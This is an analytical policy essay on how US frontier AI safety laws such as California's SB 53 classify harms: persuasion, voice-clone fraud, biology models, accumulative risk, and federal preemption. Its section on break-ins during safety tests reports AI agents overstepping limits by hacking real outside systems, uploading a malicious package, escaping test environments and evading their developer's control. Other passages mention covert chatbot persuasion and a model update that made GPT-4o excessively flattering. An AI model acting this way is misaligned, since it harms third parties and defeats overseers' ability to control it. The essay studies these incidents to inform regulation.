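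Persuasion is harder to classify. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are important evidence because people in an experiment can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

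*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

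The small covert effect is only partly reassuring. If a fifth of voters used a chatbot that secretly favoured one candidate, and 1 percent of those users switched from the other candidate as a result, the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points, more than Joe Biden's winning margin in Georgia in 2020. Votes for president are probably harder to move than opinions about an economic policy, so this calculation shows what would be possible in a very close race rather than what is likely.

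Chatbots can have a large persuasive effect even when people are told that the chatbot is trying to persuade them, so disclosure evidently doesn't make the persuasion harmless. The persuasion also depends on people talking to the chatbot. A campaign can't easily get millions of its opponents' supporters to do that, but the maker of a popular assistant already has their attention.

A compute threshold would be a poor way to choose which persuasive models to regulate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and a small open model trained this way was about as persuasive as GPT-4o.

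Mass persuasion, like a deepfake, influences what people believe, but a deepfake is a specific file that someone can label or remove. A persuasive conversation may contain only true statements. If a company secretly adjusted an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people to sway their views, it would be solely responsible for a single decision that outsiders would have almost no way to notice. In those respects, mass persuasion is closer to the risks that frontier safety laws address, and the EU's Code of Practice groups large-scale manipulation with weapons and loss of control.

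The American definition doesn't cover a stolen election, which is neither an injury nor property damage. To include it, a legislature would need a third measure of harm, and there is no obvious threshold comparable to 50 people or $1 billion. Treating open and covert persuasion separately would be more practical. Election law already requires campaigns that try to persuade openly to disclose their spending and identify their advertisements. For covert influence, a legislature could require the largest chatbot operators to test for hidden political slant and disclose the results, regardless of how much compute their models took to train. This would raise its own free speech problems, since a state official would be reading a company's judgements about politics.

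### Fraud with cloned voices

In 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could copy a voice from a three-second recording. Criminals use copied voices to impersonate a relative in trouble or a manager who wants an urgent payment.

Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the FTC. Most of those scams may not have used AI, so nobody knows whether losses from cloned voices alone have passed the $1 billion limit. Total losses could pass it even if no single theft came close. In one of the largest known deepfake frauds, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million, a fortieth of the limit, after a video call with fake colleagues.

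The U.S. House of Representatives text, like the state laws, counts theft by false pretence only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In an ordinary voice scam, a person chooses the victim, writes the script and collects the money, and the AI only generates the fake voice. The AI is also unlikely to be a frontier model, and the losses come from many separate incidents.

This result seems right for ordinary scams, because other companies are better placed to prevent them. Makers of voice-cloning tools can check that a speaker agreed to have their voice copied, though Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of the six products it examined had no effective way of doing this. Banks can delay suspicious payments. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment companies to reimburse most people who are tricked into transferring money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the cost split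 between the sending and receiving companies. Both companies therefore have a reason to stop fraud, whatever tool the criminal used.

The result is less satisfactory if frontier models start to run the whole fraud. An agent that finds victims, calls them and moves the money could meet the condition about human oversight, and thousands of copies could work at once. Each bank would see a few unusual transfers. The developer, whose servers run all the copies, might be the only company able to see that the transfers were connected. Under the single-incident rule, the developer would still have no duty to treat the thefts as one catastrophe.

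### Break-ins during safety tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers download ready-made code. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did.

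Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

The best-documented case is still OpenAI's. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the agents' escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases of health information and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company has admitted to Bonta's office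 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These incidents fit one of the listed causes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents also appear to have evaded its control by leaving the test environment. It is less clear whether the Claude cases fit either description. Anthropic's testers had asked for an attack, though not on those targets, and had mistakenly given the models internet access. If "evading control" requires a model to get past a barrier, those models may not have done so.

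The known incidents all fall far short of the casualty and damage thresholds. But SB 53 covers the risk of harm on that scale, and a model that gets into one company by accident might next time get into a hospital network. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. If a much larger attack is equally foreseeable, the risk is already catastrophic. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so false assurances about testing can violate the act even when nobody is hurt.

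The act is weaker on reporting because it generally covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt. The California Assembly's analysis of the final bill lists this limit among the amendments. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so under it OpenAI might have had to report each of its more than 80 losses of control. The government would then have known of a pattern instead of reading about one break-in.

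High thresholds make sense for deciding when officials may suspend a model, but little sense for deciding what a company must report, because an industry learns to avoid large failures by studying small ones. American pilots, for example, have reported near misses confidentially to a NASA-run system since 1976. A similar rule for AI would need to define "loss of control" in a way that separates an agent that attacks a stranger's database from one that merely ignores an instruction. The FRONTIER Act does not define the term.

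The states have meanwhile used general laws. In August, 15 of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bonta's complaint cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, property or comfort of a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The state doesn't have to prove a minimum number of victims, but it must persuade a judge that the danger extends beyond the few organisations attacked so far.

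An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that statement, but they are not evidence against Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's own monitoring was poor.

### A dangerous biology model below the threshold

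The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025, a model that reads and writes DNA much as a chatbot reads and writes text. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 2 percent of the American threshold.

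Models like this can already help design viruses. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses don't infect people, and as a precaution Arc had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. But anyone can download the weights, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found that further training a version of the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability.

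Suppose a skilled biologist uses a future model of this size to make a virus more contagious, and the resulting outbreak kills 5,000 people. The death toll is high enough, a single release caused it, and expert-level help with a biological weapon is the first cause on the list. The law still doesn't apply, because the model took too little compute to train. The model might not even count as a foundation model, since it produces only DNA and so is arguably not designed for general output.

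This is the hardest of the six results to defend, because the exclusion has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. President Biden's revoked executive order would have covered Evo 2, which used more than twenty times the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. The best argument for leaving such models out is that their developers are often universities and nonprofits that publish their work so that other scientists can use it, and that turning a designed sequence into a working virus still takes a laboratory and considerable skill.

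Other safeguards don't fully make up for the gap. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, but *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the researchers helped update the software, it still missed about 3 percent of the versions most likely to work.

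SB 53 could apply if a frontier model were also involved. A novice might ask a general-purpose assistant for help, and the assistant might choose the biology model, run it and explain how to use the results. The assistant would then have contributed materially, so its developer would have to consider this risk. The law therefore covers a novice who relies on a frontier model but not an expert who needs only the biology model. A legislature worried about the most capable attackers would want the reverse, though there are far more novices than experts.

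### Can many small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that classifying harms one by one can miss the largest danger. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. In a "decisive" catastrophe, one very powerful system causes a sudden disaster. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions over years until they fail under a shock that a healthier society would have survived.

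Her main illustration is a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, mass surveillance is routine and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets, already destabilised by AI trading, collapse. Riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments too weak to cooperate drift into war.

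SB 53 might well cover the cyberattack in this story if a frontier model carried it out alone. It would not cover anything that made the blackout so destructive. A developer that assessed the attack in isolation would also underestimate the damage, which depends on how fragile society has become.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies have collapsed without ending civilisation. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports her point, since most of those economies recovered within a few years. She also considers whether accumulating harms are too complex to track. She agrees that they are complex, but argues that governments therefore need to monitor them and that computer simulations could help to identify warning signs. She acknowledges that researchers have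 yet to build and validate such models. Her argument therefore explains how harms could accumulate, but it can't yet be used to estimate how likely that is.

She concludes that the two dangers need different institutions. For a decisive catastrophe, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For an accumulative one, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

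The legal reply is that a duty needs an identifiable event and a responsible party, so that a company knows what it must prevent and a court knows whom to penalise and for what. No single company causes a general loss of trust. If ten chatbot makers, three social networks and several governments each contributed a little, a judge would have no principled way to divide the blame, and a company could comply with every rule it knew of and still be liable for the total.

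This reply is right about SB 53 but too strong for law in general. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs were women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug decades earlier, and they couldn't tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed the women to recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Pollution law also deals with accumulation, by limiting what each factory may emit even though no single factory makes the air dangerous.

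Both solutions relied on something measurable. The drug was the same whoever made it, and an inspector can weigh sulphur dioxide. Nobody has a comparable unit for damage to public trust, or a way to measure a sexual deepfake and a wrong polling date on the same scale. Until somebody does, legislators can limit the individual harms with separate laws and fund public bodies to watch for combined effects. A monitoring body can warn that hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on the same vulnerable model without first proving which company is to blame.

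## Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms

Legislatures have limited time to write separate laws for each harm, and regulators have limited money to enforce them. Some critics argue that warnings about AI catastrophes use up attention, money and time that should go to the people AI is already harming. This objection combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that people who hear about catastrophes care less about deepfakes or biased software. The second is that such warnings lead governments to do less about those harms. The third is that AI companies welcome talk of catastrophe because preparing for a distant disaster costs them less than fixing the products they sell today.

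### Who has made the objection

In March 2023 more than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought its "fearmongering and AI hype" steered discussion towards imagined digital minds. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, blames present harms on the people and corporations that deploy automated systems and asks regulators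 to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar argument in *Scientific American* later that year. A *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

In 2016, years before ChatGPT, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned that fears about AI's future could divert effort from existing problems. Crawford later co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In 2023 the institute's leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argued in *The Atlantic* that AI already posed economic and physical threats while politicians were discussing extinction.

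*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee still thought a catastrophe could not be ruled out, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for one.

### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI's threats to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes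 and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across topics.

Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The same headlines had these effects on how people rated AI's immediate harms:

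| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. After the correction, the only statistically significant change in the table is the 0.18 rise in February, which is the opposite of the effect distraction would have.

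The best evidence for the objection in these experiments is the 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed significance (corrected P = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger June study. The June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as May's. The two results average to a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would matter little even if it were real.

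The experiments can't show what years of news coverage do, because each person read five headlines once. They also can't show how legislators behave, because a survey participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, while a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose between them. The headlines were also about threats to humanity's existence, whereas a bill like SB 53 also covers a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage.

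Later research has not settled the question. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but considers its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the contrary view that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

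Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise such campaigns. If they are right, talk of extinction is unlikely to draw much public attention away from present harms. It may even increase concern about those harms, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. The February result fits that view, but the June study found only weak support for it.

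### What state legislatures have enacted

In its *2025 State of State AI Policy*, MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, counted 144 AI laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,208 bills introduced. Of those laws, 67 concerned deepfakes and two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concerned frontier safety.

Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the pattern continued in 2026. Companion chatbots were the most active subject, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws by July 1. Eight of the states that passed them were under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Illinois was the only state about to enact a frontier safety law. Connecticut adopted one part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

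By late July 2026, 48 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 33 had passed laws on political ones, according to the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). *Tracker*, kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, covers only election deepfakes.

| Subject | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted in 2026 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
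| All AI laws | 159 | 109 by July 1 | Babwah Brennen |
| Deepfakes of all kinds | 64 by late July | 58 by late July | Ryan |
| Election deepfakes | In 7 states | In 5 states by June 15 | Public Citizen |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 by July 1 | Babwah Brennen |
| Frontier models | 2 | 1, signed in July | Babwah Brennen |

The two totals for 2025 differ by 15 because the trackers define an AI law differently. Counts of chatbot laws also depend on the definition. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found 12 in all by September. That is fewer than Babwah Brennen's total for half of 2026, because he also counted similar laws. But no plausible definition would bring the number of frontier laws close to the number on deepfakes.

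### What the counts can and cannot establish

The counts show that concern about catastrophe has not stopped states from acting on deepfakes and child safety, though they don't rule out a smaller effect on legislation. Similarly, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025 but has yet to pass a frontier safety law.

Counts of state laws can't show how many more would have passed if nobody had worried about catastrophe. They also don't measure effort, since a legislature may spend longer on one contested frontier bill than on ten deepfake bills that pass almost unanimously. The ratio of deepfake laws to frontier laws can mislead too, because each state needs its own criminal law on deepfakes, while California's SB 53 alone reaches most of the leading American developers.

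The laws are also not equally demanding. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, placed specific duties on developers or deployers. Most deepfake laws instead punish the people who make or share the images. Gebru and her co-authors wanted corporations to answer for the systems they deploy, so dozens of new criminal penalties for individual users hardly meet their demand.

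The critics have a better case on discrimination by AI systems, which was one of their main concerns from the start. Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* that dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination failed that year and none passed. In 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed its own law. The bills failed just as the first frontier safety laws passed, so the timing fits the critics' objection.

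But Babwah Brennen and colleagues offer a better explanation. They attribute the shift at least partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion efforts, which would have hurt these bills whether or not anyone was debating catastrophic risks. They also found that states passed 345 technology laws in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, with increases in nearly every category. Legislatures can't have been so short of time that each frontier law displaced a law on something else.

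Comparing states also shows no sign that frontier safety laws replaced laws on present harms. California and New York passed the first two frontier safety laws and the first two companion chatbot laws in the same year. Both states, along with Illinois, are among the four with the most AI policy actions overall in MultiState's count. However, these are large states with well-staffed legislatures, and they might have done even more on present harms without the frontier bills.

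Displacement is easier to find in government agencies, which have fixed budgets and small expert teams. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government therefore ruled out work on some present harms but gave others more attention, so the change was not a simple shift from present harms to catastrophe.

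### Whether AI companies benefit

The Wire Science questions AI companies' motives, arguing that pointing to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harms and costs they already impose. Company leaders gave critics a reason for suspicion in May 2023, when several signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

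According to the same article, there was no obvious path from existing models to an AI that could defeat every effort to contain it. That judgement looks much weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The threat also now has legal consequences for OpenAI, because California is suing the company over the attack.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps and questions whether each step causes the next. For example, critics often say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. The paper adds that companies express strong concern about immediate harms in their own communications, because those harms damage their brands.

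Companies' lobbying also fits poorly with the idea that they promoted frontier safety laws to escape other regulation. OpenAI and several technology trade associations originally opposed SB 53. The lobbying record doesn't show whether companies exaggerate the danger in public, since a company could enjoy the prestige of building something supposedly powerful enough to end the world while resisting any binding duty that followed from it. But a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it for its own benefit.

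### The opposite worry

Some people who study catastrophic risk fear the reverse, that attention to visible harms will crowd out preparation for rare ones. A committee can hear testimony from a parent whose child died after talking to a chatbot, but not from victims of an AI-assisted pandemic that hasn't happened. Voters also won't know if a safety measure prevents such a pandemic.

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on natural disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who respond to these incentives will spend too little on preparation. AI laws may likewise focus on present harms and neglect catastrophic risks, but the large number of deepfake laws doesn't prove this, since deepfakes have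 already harmed many more people than AI catastrophes have.

The two aims also overlap. Kasirzadeh and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) both argue that present harms from AI can make a later catastrophe worse. This is a reason to value some work on present harms more highly, though that work does not secure model weights.

### What the public wants

Recent polling gives politicians little reason to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and present harms. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many want it to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent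 too slowly. Most also considered it highly important to limit environmental harm and to grow the economy. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

In Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments, people thought existential harm from AI was less likely than immediate harm. By autumn 2026, survey respondents ranked human control of AI as highly as jobs. Concern may have grown after that summer's break-ins, but the surveys asked different questions of different samples. People can also think loss of control is unlikely and still want the government to prevent it.

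The poll measured support for broad goals, so it can't show whether people would prefer a frontier safety law to a chatbot law if they could have only one. It does show a gap in both kinds of law, which do little to protect workers' jobs.

### Tools that serve both purposes

Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection can help with both catastrophic and present harms, and they largely match the transparency and accountability that DAIR asked for in its statement. State laws already provide for reports by frontier developers and chatbot operators, and for audits of both.

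Sharing these tools could save money, but the savings would be limited. The same rules on auditors' independence could apply to both kinds of audit, but the expertise is harder to share. Someone who can judge whether a company's servers are safe from thieves may not know how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. Reporting in California has a different problem. SB 53's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while SB 243's reports on crisis referrals will go to the Office of Suicide Prevention, so neither office would receive both sets of reports from a company like OpenAI.

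Whistleblower protection would be the easiest to extend. SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A chatbot encouraging users to kill themselves is neither, so an employee who reports it may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. The legislature could also protect reports of severe harm to users without changing SB 53's compute threshold or its definition of catastrophic risk.

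## Dividing federal and state power between the two kinds of law

The US Constitution puts federal law above state law, so Congress can override existing state AI laws and forbid new ones, a power known as preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them add such rules. In 2025 Congress considered blocking the enforcement of nearly all state AI laws. By late 2026 its leading bill would have overridden only laws of the same type as SB 53, and the bill's Democratic sponsor was changing that ceiling to a floor.

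### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. It covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, which states could still have passed. The Senate version made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists laws that would have been blocked, including Colorado's AI Act, city bans on software that sets rents, and laws in 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling.

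The moratorium spared criminal penalties, so states could have enforced some provisions of their deepfake laws but not others. A prosecutor could still have charged someone with distributing a sexual deepfake, but the victim would generally have lost the right to sue under a state deepfake law. Montana and Arizona could not have enforced their civil penalties for election deepfakes. No state had a frontier safety law yet, but the moratorium would have made SB 53 unenforceable from the day it took effect.

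Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version that exempted state laws on children's online safety, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, since Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

### Attempts without a statute

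President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), its two immediate measures were a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and the loss of some broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

The order also told officials to draft a federal statute overriding state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The draft was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres, and how state governments buy and use AI. But this exemption applied only to the proposed statute, so it did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

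Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't do this by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

The Federal Trade Commission tried to create such a conflict. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it clashed with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state law is impliedly preempted when it gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never wrote a clause overriding it. EPIC objected that the agency has no authority to preempt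 state law. A policy statement doesn't bind judges, so it would mainly give companies an argument to use in court.

No court has tested that argument on Colorado's law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026 before a court ruled. The suits may have hastened the change, though Colorado had already postponed the act once under pressure from businesses.

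On March 20, 2026, the White House also recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a discussion draft of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) presents the draft as a single national rulebook that would also protect children and creators.

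### The June draft and the meaning of "development"

The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment. According to Bullock, that includes choosing what to train the model for, training and fine-tuning it, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept laws on how companies offer, distribute or use AI products after deployment. They would also have kept laws that apply to everyone and common-law claims such as product liability.

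This line resembles the one between frontier safety laws and harm-specific laws, but it isn't the same. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the draft would turn into national standards. It also lists two more California laws that the draft would wholly or partly override, neither of which concerns catastrophic risk.

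One is AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. The other is SB 942, which requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced mandatory marking with voluntary standards. These marks help people recognise deepfakes, so the draft would have weakened a state's defences against them, even on its sponsor's reading.

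Another problem was that the ban on state laws covered "any" model, while the federal safety duties covered only frontier developers. A state could not have regulated how the developer of a small biology model like Evo 2 trained it, and the federal duties would not have applied to that developer either.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complaining that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". It also reports that the draft would not override the Illinois law and others like it, which contradicts Trahan's office. Readers could evidently disagree about the draft's effect even on the laws at the centre of the proposal.

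### Whether courts would look at wording or effect

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the draft would have preempted state laws on much more than frontier safety. His argument depends on how judges read preemption clauses. Under a facial test, a federal clause overrides a state law only if the words of the state law regulate the forbidden subject. Under a functional test, the clause also overrides a state law that regulates something else but has the same effect.

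How far a federal law overrides state law depends partly on the wording Congress chooses. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email, overrides state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, which suggests a facial test, based on the text of the state law. Other statutes override any state law "relating to" a subject, a phrase that courts have read very broadly. "Specifically regulating" falls somewhere between the two, and Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses it, so no precedent settles what it means.

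His main example of the functional test is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2012. California had banned slaughterhouses from processing pigs that couldn't walk, and had banned the sale of their meat. A federal law stops states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that its sales ban regulated sales rather than slaughterhouse operations. The court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", because a slaughterhouse that can't sell the meat has to change how it handles the animals. If such bans were allowed, any state could evade the federal law by rewriting its rules for slaughterhouses as rules about selling meat.

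The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids companies to offer minors any chatbot that will engage in sexual role play. The law's text regulates what a company offers. But if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a judge could treat the law as regulating training, which the June draft reserved to the federal government.

Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" have overridden Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA). That act forbids developing an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, or one that imitates a child while describing sexual conduct. He is less sure that the draft would have overridden state laws on children and chatbots, such as Idaho's, because they regulate the companies that operate chatbots.

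The meat case is a weaker precedent for the June draft than it first appears. The federal meat law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, which is broader than the draft's "specifically regulating", and Bullock acknowledges that the clauses in his examples are broader. The draft also expressly protected laws on offering and distributing AI products. TRAIGA forbids both developing and distributing the prohibited systems, so Texas might have kept its ban on distribution, which matters most once an app is on sale.

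Even so, a company needs only a plausible argument to sue. A case over an untested phrase could easily last most of the three years before the clause expired. Meanwhile, a judge might suspend the state law, and other legislatures might hesitate to pass similar ones.

### What a company can fix only in training

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to the line between development and deployment on technical grounds. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that a deployer can't make the changes that safety laws require, because it can't see the training data or change the weights. ARI says the only way to comply with a rule that chatbots must not encourage suicide, or that image generators must not produce abuse material, is to train the model differently. It therefore considers such rules to be about development,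 whatever the statute calls them.

If that is correct, Bullock's argument becomes much stronger, because a functional test would override a law that companies can satisfy only through training. How much of state child safety law the June draft would have put at risk therefore depends on whether ARI is right about the technology.

Companies can meet many duties without changing a model's weights. A chatbot operator can detect suicidal messages with a separate filter, direct the user to a crisis line, check ages, or end a conversation. X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users within weeks. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable also work outside the main model, although Anthropic rather than a deployer built them.

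ARI has a better case when the fault is in the model's general behaviour. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, a small company renting the model could have added warnings but couldn't have undone the update. Filters also catch specific messages more easily than a tendency to agree with a troubled user over several weeks.

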